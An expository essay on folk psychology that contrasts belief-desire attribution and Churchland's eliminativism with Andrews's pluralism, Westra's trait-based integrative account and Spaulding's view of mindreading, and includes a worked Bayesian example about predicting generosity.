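# Pluralistic folk psychology and prediction without beliefs and desires

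## Belief-desire psychology and the argument for eliminating it

Folk psychology is the ordinary practice of predicting, explaining and judging what people do, with whatever concepts people use for it. If a woman looks out of her window and picks up an umbrella, for example, her neighbor would explain that she thinks it is going to rain and doesn't want to get wet. A neighbor who knew both things in advance could have predicted that she would pick it up.

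The answer mentions two mental states, her belief that it is going to rain and her desire that she stay dry. Philosophers call such states propositional attitudes, meaning mental states whose content can be stated in a that-clause. The same content can go with different attitudes, since she might also hope or fear that it is going to rain. The neighbor used belief-desire attribution, which means predicting or explaining an act by what the agent believes and wants. This method needs both states, because someone who expects rain but enjoys getting soaked will leave the umbrella behind. The philosopher Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, made the same point about animals. We can infer what they think from their actions only if we assume something about what they want, and vice versa.

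From the 1980s into the 2000s, many philosophers wrote as though attributing beliefs and desires were all of folk psychology. Mölder (2016) collects several of their definitions in *Mind and Folk Psychology*. Daniel Dennett, who claims to have coined the term in its current sense in 1981, used it to mean the talent for interpreting people, animals and even thermostats as agents with beliefs and goals. Alvin Goldman meant the everyday understanding and use of mental concepts, "especially the propositional attitudes". Daniel Hutto put belief-desire psychology at the center of folk psychology. By 2006 a standard textbook, Jaegwon Kim's *Philosophy of Mind*, defined folk psychology partly as the use of propositional attitudes to explain and predict what people will do.

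In *Introduction to Folk Psychology*, Andrews, Spaulding and Westra (2020) trace the habit to a dispute over mechanism. According to theory theory, people predict and explain behavior by reasoning from a theory, represented in their brains, of how circumstances, mental states and behavior are related. According to simulation theory, people temporarily adopt the other person's perspective and use their own minds to work out what that person will think or do. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who took part in the debate, called these the only two games in town. But both are theories of how people attribute propositional attitudes, so settling the dispute would not have shown how much everyday prediction depends on attributing them.

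### The false-belief task

Psychologists came to the same focus through research on a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", meaning that they impute mental states to themselves and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because imputing them yields predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas, then let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. But she might have recognized a familiar sequence and picked the photograph that completed it, and they granted that expectations in highly familiar situations rest on such associations.

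Several commentators saw that a better test would need to involve a false belief. As Bloom and German (2000) retell the reasoning in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, an onlooker who knows that there is chocolate in the basket can predict that a hungry person will look there without thinking about that person's mind. The person's belief and the chocolate's actual location lead to different predictions only when the belief is false. Bennett suggested letting the chimpanzee watch someone sneak a box away behind the man's back.

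Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the idea into an experiment for children in 1983. In the original version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a puppet named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to the refrigerator. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where he will look for it. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know the chocolate was moved. According to results reprinted in *Theory of Mind*, an entry in PsychTable's online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both of the stories they saw, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. In a simpler version from 1985, which became the standard one, Sally leaves an object in a basket and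 Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Three-year-olds have failed such tasks across hundreds of replications, according to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021). Many researchers concluded that children acquire the concept of belief at about four. The task became, in the words of Andrews and colleagues, the "gold standard" of developmental research on folk psychology.

Bloom and German thought that researchers had inferred too much from the false-belief task. A child may fail it because she has lost track of the story or cannot set aside what is in front of her. Three-year-olds also fail when asked what an out-of-date photograph shows, a task that does not involve beliefs. Children who fail the false-belief task also still show some grasp of other minds. Two-year-olds who want help reaching a toy name it and point to it more often if their parent was out of the room when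 the toy was put on the shelf.

Studies of infants have made the question even less settled. In some eye-tracking studies, infants seem to anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, years before they can answer the question about Maxi. But *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* (2024) reports that many attempts to replicate one influential finding in two-year-olds have failed. Even a reliable result would have a simpler explanation. Infants might follow a rule of behavior such as "people go to where they last saw something", which also gives the right answer about Maxi. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews this proposal among several.

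The task's design also limits what it can show. Wimmer and Perner built it so that the easy ways of predicting what someone will do, by looking at where things are, would give the wrong answer. It can therefore help to show whether a child is able to attribute a belief, but not how often people do so outside the laboratory, when the easy ways work.

### Churchland's argument

If folk psychology is fundamentally a theory about beliefs and desires, one can ask whether it is true. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argued that it is probably false. His position, eliminativism, is that propositional attitudes such as beliefs and desires do not exist and that a mature science will drop them. The argument has four steps.

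1. **Folk psychology is an empirical theory.** People explain and predict one another with remarkable success, and explanation requires laws, if only rough ones. Churchland writes some of them out. If a person desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and is able to bring it about that *q*, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, the person brings it about that *q*. (Let *p* be "I stay dry" and *q* be "I carry an umbrella", and out comes the umbrella.) The form is that of a law in physics, such as the law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*. Physics exploits relations between numbers, and folk psychology exploits relations between propositions, such as entailment.

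2. **Its central posits are propositional attitudes.** "Belief" and "desire" get their meaning from the laws in which they figure, as "mass" does. That another person has beliefs is a hypothesis, which earns its keep by explaining what the person does. Introspection offers no way around this, because on Churchland's view people who look inward and find beliefs are applying the same theory to themselves.

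3. **The theory does badly.** It sheds almost no light on mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It treats learning as the storing and handling of propositional attitudes, yet handling them is itself a skill that infants have to learn. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and its territory has shrunk, since people once explained the wind and the sea by their anger. Meanwhile physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are growing together into a single account of human beings, in which belief and desire have no visible place.

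4. **So the posits probably do not exist.** Churchland expects neuroscience to displace them, much as chemistry displaced the four spirits by which alchemists explained the properties of inanimate matter.

Churchland hedges the conclusion. He calls folk psychology "quite probably" false, accepts that it could still be successfully reduced to neuroscience, and argues only that, given the facts, people must take elimination seriously.

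Showing that a theory is false is not enough to show that the things it posits don't exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, compare two cases. Astronomers who abandoned Ptolemy's theory concluded that he had been wrong about the planets, not that there were no planets, whereas chemists who abandoned the phlogiston theory of burning concluded that there is no phlogiston. No general rule separates the two kinds of case. One has to look in the new theory for something to identify with the old posit, and they admit that whether anything comes close enough is a judgment call. The last step of Churchland's argument is therefore a prediction that a finished neuroscience will contain nothing much like a belief.

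Functionalists deny that neuroscience could ever show that beliefs don't exist. They hold that a belief is whatever state plays a certain causal role, regardless of its material, so findings about neurons only show how that role is filled. Churchland replies that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way, by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" was only ever a functional state, a disposition to reflect light, liquefy under heat and so on. The defense would then have protected a false theory. Other critics object that eliminativism refutes itself, because nobody can assert it without believing it. Churchland answers that a vitalist could have dismissed doubters in the same way, by arguing that a speaker without vital spirit would be dead.

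Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, also argued that the term "folk psychology" is ambiguous, which makes it unclear which theory eliminativists are calling false. It can refer to a theory inside people's heads that they use to predict one another, or to a theory that a philosopher could assemble from the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people accept. If simulation theory is right, there may be no theory of the first sort to be false, but the platitudes could still be false.

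Ramsey and colleagues added a more specific argument for elimination. They argued that common sense treats beliefs and desires as separate states, each with its own content, and that any one of them can be active on an occasion while the others are inactive. For example, Alice goes to her office, where she wants both to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. On the common-sense view, it may be that only the second desire made her go, and there is a fact about whether it did. They then trained a small connectionist network, a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, to judge sixteen sentences such as "Dogs have fur" true or false. It learned all sixteen and correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. But no part of the network stored any single sentence, because every judgment used many connections and each connection contributed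 to many sentences. A second network, trained on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, differed from the first in many scattered places, none of which by itself represented the extra sentence. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur was active in a judgment while the rest was inactive. If human memory works like this, nothing in the head corresponds to the beliefs of common sense. They defended only this conditional claim and took no position on whether human memory does work like this. They also conceded that finding a hidden sentence-by-sentence code in such networks would seriously undermine their case.

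### The premise that pluralists dispute

Both arguments take it that folk psychology is mainly a theory of beliefs and desires. Churchland says that everyday explanations and predictions "standardly" refer to desires, beliefs, fears, intentions and the like. That is a claim about what ordinary people do, and Churchland treats it as evident. It is the premise that pluralists reject, because they count belief-desire attribution as one method among several. (Churchland's own examples are a little wider than the premise: among the things that people once ascribed to nature he lists the generosity of a river, and generosity is a trait of character.)

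The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from Hutto in which John predicts that Betty will stop at a red light. He might reason that Betty wants to be safe, believes that stopping is safest, and will act accordingly. Or he might rely on the generalization that most drivers stop at red lights, which gives him the same prediction without considering Betty's mind.

Besides generalizations about drivers, people can use traits, habits, stereotypes, norms, roles and scripts to predict behavior without attributing beliefs and desires. A trait is a lasting tendency that shows across many situations, so a cautious woman takes an umbrella, double-checks the door and arrives early for trains. A habit is narrower, a learned tendency to respond in one way to one kind of cue whatever the agent's current reasons, as when she lifts the umbrella off its hook every morning, even under a clear sky. A stereotype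 is a generalization about the members of a social category, such as "Londoners carry umbrellas", and is often about traits. Norms are shared standards of what people in a situation ought to do, such as the standard that visitors leave a dripping umbrella by the door. A role is a social position that carries norms for whoever fills it, so hotel guests can expect the doorman to hold an umbrella over them without wondering what the doorman wants. A script is a stored sequence of the acts that people expect in a familiar setting, such as sitting down, ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant.

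How people predict behavior is a separate question from which mental states the person acting has. John may predict that Betty will stop without considering her beliefs, even though she stops because she believes that the light is red. Conversely, people have sincerely attributed anger to the wind, which has none. So finding that people seldom attribute beliefs would not show that beliefs don't exist, and a neuroscience without beliefs would not show that people seldom attribute them.

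The two questions are connected at one point in Churchland's reasoning. Churchland says the hypothesis that other people have beliefs is credible to the degree that it explains and predicts their behavior better than its rivals do. Everyday predictions of behavior are mostly successful, but how strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on how many of the successful ones people made by attributing beliefs.

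## The view that attributing beliefs is one method among many

The philosopher Kristin Andrews set out pluralism in the paper *It's in your nature* (2008) and the book *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012). Andrews predicts that her daughter will wake at seven because her daughter normally does. She predicts that a taxi driver she has never met will take her home because she knows what taxi drivers do. She sees no need in either case to work out what anybody believes.

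Knowing what someone believes and wants is often not enough for a prediction anyway. If Fred believes that there is a tiger in front of him and doesn't want it to eat him, he might run, back away slowly or freeze. Conversely, a teacher can predict that a student will turn up at three for a make-up exam because he said he would, and people generally do what they say. One might object that the teacher cannot understand the student without attributing a belief to him. Andrews answers with young children. A toddler whose father says "I'm going to chase you!" expects him to chase her. She has to know that her father is an agent, unlike a tape recorder that plays the same words, but she is too young to pass the false-belief task. (This answer assumes that children who fail the task cannot attribute beliefs, which the disputed studies of infants have made less certain.)

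### Five theses

Andrews sums up the view she opposes in four principles. Propositional attitudes cause all intentional behavior. Folk psychology is the attribution of those attitudes. Only a folk psychologist can predict, explain and interpret behavior with robust success. A single cognitive mechanism does both the predicting and the explaining. She keeps the principle about success, which she treats as part of what "folk psychology" means, and rejects the others. Her own theses are these:

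1. Only a folk psychologist can predict, explain and interpret behavior with robust success.
2. Folk psychology is a social competence with many parts. It includes recognizing what someone is doing, justifying it, making it seem normal and coordinating with it, as well as predicting and explaining it.
3. Many cognitive mechanisms support these abilities. How good a folk psychologist someone is depends on how many of the abilities she has and how well she has mastered them.
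4. As people see it, moods, emotions, propositional attitudes and other things sometimes cause intentional behavior, and traits, dispositions or a person's history sometimes influence it.
5. To be a folk psychologist, one has to recognize that there are intentional agents and be fairly good at telling them from other things.

According to the theses, folk psychology comes in degrees, so a toddler or a chimpanzee can have some of it without being able to attribute beliefs.

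The fourth thesis is about how people see behavior. When Andrews and colleagues restated it in 2020, they left out the words "seen as", which turned it into a claim about what causes behavior. Andrews says that ordinary people might be wrong about the mind, as early astronomers were about the sky, but she leaves that question aside. Her pluralism is therefore neutral on whether beliefs exist.

### The methods

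Andrews takes most of her list of methods from social psychology. People can predict what someone will do from that person's past behavior or traits, the situation, norms, stereotypes, or what they themselves would do.

Induction over past behavior is among the simplest of these methods. A waiter expects a regular customer to order a tall soy latte because she always does. He doesn't need to know why she orders it, just as a driver can expect the car to start without knowing how the engine works. In a 1974 study that Andrews describes, Walter Mischel and colleagues asked people to predict how many hours Paul, a college runner, would train for next week's meet. They could first see either how many hours he trained last week or his best friend's estimate of how hardworking he was. Significantly more chose the hours. People can also use induction without much awareness of it. They judge a close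 friend's honesty better than a stranger's, perhaps because they have come to associate some small sign with the friend's lies.

People also generalize about what anyone would do in a given situation. Someone looking for a cyclist who has just come home from a long ride would try the kitchen and the bathroom. Most people can predict that a Nobel Prize winner will give a grateful speech because past winners have done so, without imagining what they would do in the winner's place. Norms support predictions too, for example that people who call a meeting will show up for it. People also rely heavily on traits, at least when they describe each other. In one study, 65% of the terms students used in confidential descriptions of their classmates were trait terms.

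People also predict others' behavior from their own. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Repent!", and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do it. Those who had agreed estimated more than half, while those who had refused estimated less than a quarter. Ross and colleagues considered these estimates irrational because the students were generalizing from a single case. The psychologist Robyn Dawes disagreed, arguing that if all you know about some people is that they belong to your own group, your behavior is evidence about theirs, just as any other member's would be.

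Andrews thinks projection of this kind is simpler than simulation, though the two look alike. Unlike someone who merely projects, a simulator has to adjust for differences between the other person's beliefs and her own. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants compared two men who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone said that the second man would be more upset. Some simulation theorists counted this in their favor, but the participants knew of no differences between either man's beliefs and their own, so they only had to think about which situation would upset them more.

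The methods overlap, and people often use several at once. A male student who wonders what a woman in his class will do might consider what he would do, what women generally do and what students generally do, and his mood will affect his prediction. Psychologists once thought that people use stereotypes only when they know nothing about someone's past behavior, but later studies found that gender stereotypes often survive evidence against them. Andrews concludes that it would be a mistake to look for a decision tree showing which method people use when.

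A critic can say that predictors who use any of these methods still attribute beliefs without noticing. Van Leeuwen (2013), in a review also titled *Do Apes Read Minds?*, points out that the cyclist will go to the kitchen only if he knows where it is. We would change our prediction if we learned that he didn't know, but this doesn't show that we had attributed that knowledge to him when we made the prediction. We would also change our prediction about the car if we learned that its battery was dead, and it doesn't follow that a driver thinks about the battery whenever she turns the key.

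Van Leeuwen also notes that Andrews's wider aims require only that people *sometimes* predict without attributing attitudes. The examples make this modest claim plausible. In the book, Andrews goes further and claims that people think about one another's emotions, personality, past behavior and social position more often than about their beliefs and desires. Examples can't establish this claim because it is about frequency.

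### Whether traits are shorthand for beliefs and desires

Van Leeuwen's objection is most plausible for traits. When we predict that Sue will give to hunger relief because she is generous, perhaps we only mean that she wants to help others and believes that a donation would help them. Andrews gives three arguments against this in the 2008 paper.

She first argues that attributing traits cannot be the same as attributing beliefs and desires, because children learn the two at different ages. Children can talk about other people's beliefs and desires at three and a half, but they do not predict behavior from traits until elementary school. Rholes and Ruble showed children between five and ten videos of characters acting in easily labeled ways. Even when the younger children described the behavior with the right trait term, they were unlikely to use it to predict what the character would do later.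 The age difference shows that the two abilities are distinct, but a trait could still be a summary of many beliefs and desires, in which case we would expect children to learn about traits later. Children also learn to add before they learn to multiply, even though multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition.

Andrews sees this, and argues next that people can use traits without understanding belief at all. Her evidence is Social Stories, a method for teaching social skills to autistic children. A child might learn to call a smiling person "happy" and to expect happy people to laugh and hug. According to Andrews, the child can then use the word to make predictions without having learned to understand beliefs and desires. If so, a label can connect one behavior directly with another. But happiness is a mood, and Andrews herself counts emotional states as mental states, which weakens the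 example. "Generous" would be harder to teach this way, since handing someone money can be a gift or a bribe. The therapy also shows only that such prediction is possible. Andrews says that other people *could* predict from traits in the same way, and that without good evidence to the contrary we shouldn't treat traits as shorthand.

Her last argument is that we explain people by traits they would not claim for themselves. Mary fails to hold the elevator because she is self-centered. She doesn't believe that she is self-centered, and if asked she might say "I didn't notice you". Another woman sincerely believes in racial equality and goes to anti-racist rallies, but discriminates without knowing it. Being self-centered or racist cannot be these women's reason for what they do, so an explanation by traits need not give the person's reasons. But it might still refer to her beliefs and desires.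 Mary can care very little about other people's convenience without ever thinking that she is self-centered. Andrews also stresses that people often misreport why they acted. If the woman who discriminates can be wrong about why she acts, she can also be wrong about what she believes.

The best example in the paper is a couple's long engagement. A friend asked why the bride wanted one might say, "She's a careful person who takes things slowly." The bride has no doubts about her fiancé and doesn't want more time to assess him. Saying that she desires to take things slowly would only repeat the trait in other words. Andrews compares the case to one from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, in which Jane, in a wave of hatred for Joan, tears at Joan's photo with her nails. To give Jane a standard reason, we would have to say that she believes the photo is Joan, or that scratching it will damage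 Joan's face, and she believes neither.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan worried that traits explain nothing. Saying that Jack stole candy because he is a juvenile delinquent may only mean that he does that sort of thing. Andrews replies that a trait explains an action when it gives us further information. If Jack is a delinquent, for example, he probably wasn't testing the store's security system.

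Evan Westra objects that even if all this is right, traits could still normally work with beliefs and desires in one system. *In defense of pluralist theory* (Fiebich 2021) sees no conflict, because Andrews claimed only that "at least some" traits resist translation into attitudes. The engagement is enough to support that claim.

### A driver at a red light

Understanding a single act can require several methods. Suppose John expects Betty to stop at a red light because that is what drivers do, but she drives through it. Andrews and colleagues say that an observer might then consider her emotions, character or reasons, or might take her action as support for a stereotype about race or gender.

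How John explains Betty's running a red light affects what he expects next. If he decides that she is angry, he will expect her to stop at red lights again once she calms down. If he decides that she is reckless, he will expect her to run the next one as well. If he thinks she mistook the light for green, he will expect her to stop next time, and if he thinks she is rushing someone to the hospital, he will expect her to go through again after looking both ways. If he puts it down to how "those people" drive, he will change his expectations of other drivers too. Only the explanations about the mistaken light and the hospital involve attributing a belief or desire to Betty. John could also combine explanations, for example by concluding that she is reckless and in a hurry.

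### No default method

Theory theorists and simulation theorists could accept much of this, since they agree that people have more than one way of understanding others. According to Fiebich, the disagreement is about whether one way is the default. Theory theorists say people normally rely on a theory and occasionally simulate, and simulation theorists say the reverse. Interaction theorists say we mostly perceive emotions and intentions directly in how people move and act with us. Hybrid theorists make the stronger claim that one process is part of every case. Pluralists reject all of these defaults. Shaun Gallagher, a leading interaction theorist, once called direct perception our "primary and pervasive" way of understanding people, but has since given up the idea that there is a default.

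Andrews offers some evidence in a blog post, *Pluralistic Folk Psychology*. Adults who have watched a scene are slightly slower to answer a question about what a character believes than one about where an object is, which suggests that they were not keeping track of the belief as they watched. She suspects that even children who pass the false-belief task may have learned only that people look for things where they left them. When she and Peter Verbeek asked children to explain their answers, none of the three-year-olds and only 15% of the four- and five-year-olds said anything that could count as attributing a belief, though children may use a concept without mentioning it. Van Leeuwen adds that in some versions of the task an experimenter moves the object, so the character never left it anywhere. The rule that infants might follow, that people look for things where they last *saw* them,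 would still work in those versions.

If there is no default method, something else must determine which one people use on a given occasion. Fiebich thinks that pluralism must explain what this is before it can be a real alternative, and that Andrews's book did not. Andrews's later work emphasizes norms, and Gallagher's emphasizes the interaction itself. Fiebich's own answer, which she developed with Max Coltheart in 2015, is fluency, meaning how easy or difficult a mental task feels. She and Coltheart propose that people generally use the method that takes the least effort. When a person or social group is familiar, people often predict by association, linking that person or group with certain traits and behavior in familiar contexts. They reason about beliefs when the easy methods fail or when it is especially important to be right, as in a job interview.

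Fiebich applies this to children as well. She argues that four- and five-year-olds reason about beliefs in the false-belief task. When the character's belief is true, they instead use a shortcut based on what the character could see, perhaps because the task feels hard only when the belief is false. So Fiebich and Andrews, both pluralists, disagree about the false-belief task, the most famous experiment in the field.

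"Use the easiest method" is a rule for choosing among methods rather than another default, since the easiest method varies with the person and the occasion. A wife may predict what her husband will order from his habits, while a new waiter has to guess from how the husband is looking at the menu.

### What pluralism rules out

In the same post, Andrews admits that pluralism is vague, because it "amounts to saying it's all very complicated". If pluralists claimed only that things are complicated, their view would fit any evidence. Andrews and colleagues call pluralism a "big tent" research program, with room for people who still work within theory theory.

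Pluralism would be hard to defend if creatures without a concept of belief could not predict intentional behavior, or if people's predictions from habits and traits failed whenever something kept them from thinking about beliefs. It also implies that no single test, such as the one about Maxi's chocolate, can separate those who have a folk psychology from those who don't.

Pluralism alone does not imply how often people attribute beliefs, but Fiebich and Coltheart's fluency proposal predicts when they will do it more. The proposal would be wrong if people thought as much about the beliefs of a colleague making her usual morning coffee as about those of a stranger pouring coffee into a plant pot.

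## The view that traits and stereotypes work through beliefs and desires

When a dinner guest pours his coffee into a plant pot, a guess about what he believes and wants helps to predict what he will do next, while his role as a guest and the usual script for dinners do not. If he thinks the coffee is awful and wants to spare his host's feelings, he will probably say it was delicious and refuse a second cup. If he believes coffee is good for plants, he may move on to the next pot. If he believes his host is trying to poison him, he will leave.

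An observer can make these predictions without having seen any such case, because people can combine the contents of beliefs and desires without limit. Anyone who can think about hosts, coffee and poison can suppose that the guest believes his host has poisoned the coffee. Even twenty possible beliefs and twenty desires make 400 pairs, and nobody has to learn separately what follows from each. Churchland's law, that people do what they believe will get them what they want, covers every pair in which the belief bears on the desire, but a trait or a script helps only in situations that resemble the ones in which the observer learned it.

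Associations between traits and behavior are of little use in new situations. This is the best reason to keep beliefs and desires at the center of folk psychology, and Evan Westra makes it part of his case against the pluralists in *Character and theory of mind* (2018). Andrews had already granted this limitation, but she didn't think it mattered much, since people spend most of their time in fairly familiar situations.

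Unlimited contents also create a problem, because any behavior fits a great many of them. In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) give the example of Maxi, who might think that his chocolate is in the cupboard every day except Thursdays, or might know where his mother likes to keep food and expect her to have moved it. People ignore these possibilities because they know how such stories work, but outside stories they have to narrow down the options themselves. Apperly and colleagues write that after forty years of research, nobody knows how people settle on any specific mental state. They propose that people think of a few candidates and choose among them based on what others around them would find plausible. Westra's compatible proposal is that people narrow the options by considering character.

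### Westra's hierarchy

Someone who raises an open hand may be about to wave, salute, give a high five, tell us to stop or slap us. The movement alone doesn't show which, but an observer who already has some idea of what the person wants can check whether the movement fits it. Westra thinks that observers get this initial idea from traits. His account is integrative, meaning that traits and stereotypes inform belief-desire reasoning instead of replacing it.

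The account arranges what people attribute to one another by how long it lasts. Traits can last for much of a lifetime, desires and goals come and go, and an intention to move a hand is over almost at once. What an observer thinks about the longer-lasting states affects what she expects of the briefer ones. In the language of probability, a trait supplies priors, which are the probabilities that she gives to various hypotheses about a person's beliefs and desires before she looks at the evidence of the occasion. Those hypotheses then predict the act. If the person does something else, she can revise her view of his desires, her view of his character, or neither. (Stereotypes come in at the top, by suggesting which traits a stranger has.)

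Suppose you think Tom is dishonest, and a woman drops her wallet in front of him. You would expect him to want the wallet, and so to check whether anyone is watching, bend down as if to tie his shoe, and pocket it. If the woman suddenly turned around, you would expect him to hand it over as though he had meant to all along. If you thought Tom was honest, you might also expect him to look around, pick up the wallet and hand it back, but with a different aim.

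Westra argues that pluralists cannot capture this difference if they treat traits as mere associations between situations and behavior. He also says that Tom's dishonesty and the dropped wallet don't lead to any particular prediction until we add a desire. That seems too strong, since "he'll keep it" follows easily enough from "he's dishonest". The desire instead helps to predict the details, such as the part involving the shoe.

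We can also use traits to form prior expectations about what someone believes. We expect a gullible person to believe what she hears, and a paranoid person to think that two people whispering in a corner are talking about him. In a later paper (2020), Westra concludes that people ordinarily understand traits as tendencies to form certain mental states. For example, they expect a compassionate person to want to help people in need and to feel sad when she sees them suffer.

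Theory theorists can accept all this by adding one more kind of cause to the theory they think people use. Simulation theorists have more trouble, because nobody can simulate an impulsive person by reasoning from the premise "I am impulsive". Someone who reflected on that premise would probably become less impulsive. Simulation theorists could say that people use traits to choose which beliefs and desires to simulate, but they would then need something other than simulation to explain how people choose.

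Like Andrews, Westra describes how people think about traits and leaves open whether anyone has them. An idea can be part of how people think even if it is false. For example, even educated adults tend to predict that a ball whirled on a string will keep curving after someone lets it go, though physicists gave up the idea behind that prediction long ago.

### Restaurants and tips

Westra's main objection to the pluralists concerns what counts as the same situation. Suppose an observer connects generosity with leaving large tips in restaurants. If she applies this to every restaurant, she will expect a generous woman to leave a large tip even after terrible service, or when a friend is paying. If she divides situations very finely, she will have expectations about sushi restaurants with good lighting but none about those with bad lighting. Westra's solution is that the situation consists of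 whatever the woman herself believes is relevant to her goals. The observer therefore has to think about the woman's beliefs and desires to know which differences matter.

A pluralist can answer that people learn from experience which differences matter. Drivers learn that cold mornings affect whether the car starts and that the color of the sky doesn't, without attributing beliefs to the car. This answer works better for differences people have met before, such as bad service, than for new ones. Suppose a generous woman finds out that the owner of the restaurant keeps the waiters' tips. Most of us would expect her to leave no tip on the card and give the waiter cash instead, though few of us have seen anyone do this.

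Andrews argues that people can understand traits without understanding beliefs. Westra thinks that even if they can, they normally use the two together, so the dispute is about what people ordinarily do. In the 2020 paper he warns that if pluralists claim only that someone *could* use traits without thinking about minds, cognitive scientists will have little reason to care. He also concedes that pluralism never depended on traits alone, and that pluralists may be right about the rest of folk psychology.

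### A worked example

A calculation with made-up numbers makes the disagreement more precise. You have just met Ruth, and you think there is a 0.5 chance that she is generous. If she is generous, the chance that she will want to help on a given occasion is 0.8, and if she isn't, it is 0.3. If she wants to help, the chance that she will help is 0.9, and if she doesn't, it is 0.1.

To predict what Ruth will do, you add up the two ways in which she might come to help, with the desire and without it:

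- If she is generous, the chance of help is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- If she is not generous, it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

Since you think that the two cases are equally likely, your forecast is halfway between them, at 0.54.

Now Ruth helps someone. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is generous rises to (0.5 × 0.74) / 0.54, or about 0.69. The predicted chance that she will help next time rises to about 0.61.

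Then you learn that Ruth didn't want to help, and did it only because her boss was watching. In the example, people who don't want to help have a 0.1 chance of helping whether they are generous or not, so her helping is no longer evidence about her character. But her lack of desire is evidence that she isn't generous, because generous people lack the desire only 20% of the time and others lack it 70% of the time. The chance that Ruth is generous falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.22, and the forecast that she will help falls to about 0.43, which is lower than when you first met her.

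| What you know about Ruth | Chance that she is generous | Chance that she helps next time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| She helped once | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| She helped once and wanted to | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| She helped once without wanting to | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Before there was evidence about Ruth's desire, however, including desires in the calculation made no difference to the prediction. Someone who had noticed only that generous people help 74% of the time and others 34% of the time, and who never thought about desires, would also have raised their prediction from 0.54 to 0.61.

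A pluralist can point out that much of the time we see what people do and learn nothing more about why, and that the shortcut then gives the same forecast with less effort. Because the forecasts are the same, we also can't tell from them which method someone used. Westra can reply that evidence about motives is common and that people respond to it. In experiments he cites, for example, people were slower to credit someone with a helpful character if he showed signs of being unwilling. An observer who used only the shortcut would treat Ruth's grudging help like any other help and keep the forecast at 0.61.

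The pluralist could add a category to the shortcut. Given the numbers above, generous people help grudgingly 2% of the time and others 7% of the time. An observer who had noticed this, and who recognized grudging help by the sighs, would also conclude that Ruth has a 0.22 chance of being generous. But people can learn about a motive in many other ways, for instance from an e-mail, a rumor or a bonus that Ruth was hoping for. The shortcut would need a new category for each of these, learned from experience. An observer who includes the desire in the calculation only has to work out what each piece of evidence implies about what Ruth wanted. This is the argument from combinable contents again, and it is strongest when the evidence is new.

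In the example, once you know that Ruth wants to help, the chance that she will is 0.9, whether or not she is generous. Westra might not want this to hold for every trait. It may be true of generosity, but it is less plausible for impulsiveness. If two people both want a third drink and both believe that they will regret it, the impulsive one is more likely to order it. Westra himself says that character may affect how long people deliberate and how much weight they give to a desire, as well as which desires they have.

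People don't revise their opinion of someone after every surprise, and Westra thinks they are right not to, because some surprises are noise. He describes a 2013 study in which Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske introduced participants to two "expert consultants" with whom they would later do a joint task. Some participants could win $50 depending on how the joint task went, and others depending on a task they did alone. All of them then read statements about the consultants in a brain scanner. When the prize depended on the joint task, a region involved in forming impressions responded more to statements that clashed with what participants had already heard than to statements that fit. The pattern reversed when the prize depended on the solo task. Westra takes this to mean that people put effort into revising their view of someone when that person matters to their plans. Fiebich and Coltheart,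 who think that people use the easiest method unless it is important to be right, would expect much the same.

### Spaulding on what mindreading is for

The philosopher Shannon Spaulding makes such differences in motivation central to her account in *How We Understand Others* (2018). She agrees with Westra that attributing mental states is an important part of everyday life, but she thinks most philosophers have wrongly treated it as one uniform process whose purpose is to explain behavior accurately, usually in terms of beliefs.

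She first has to defend the claim that mindreading is common. Shaun Gallagher, Daniel Hutto and others argue that people consciously think about someone's mind only when the person's behavior is puzzling, and that unconscious mindreading isn't the best explanation of how they deal with others the rest of the time. In a blog post about the book, Spaulding grants that it sounds odd to say that someone explained an act unconsciously, though it doesn't sound odd to say that someone unconsciously interpreted an act or anticipated the next one. If so, we could be reading minds all day without noticing. This removes an objection to her claim but doesn't show that we read minds that often.

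Her positive argument is that mindreading happens together with the methods that pluralists list beside it. In a comment under another post, *A Broader Conception of Mindreading*, she says that inferring traits, applying stereotypes and attributing mental states are not separate processes in the mind. She suspects that sometimes even the concepts can't be separated, since we could hardly think of someone as nurturing without assuming something about what that person cares about. That seems right about "nurturing", but it is less clear for the bride who is "a careful person who takes things slowly", so the argument has to be made for each trait separately.

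Spaulding, in *Do You See What I See?*, describes three common goals and the methods that go with them. People aim for accuracy when a lot depends on being right, when they will have to answer for their judgment, or when something unexpected happens. They then look for evidence and weigh it deliberately. A hiring committee, for example, tries to work out which candidate will be friendly and which will want to stay. (The committee is asking about a trait and a desire in the same breath, which suits Spaulding's view that the two go together.)

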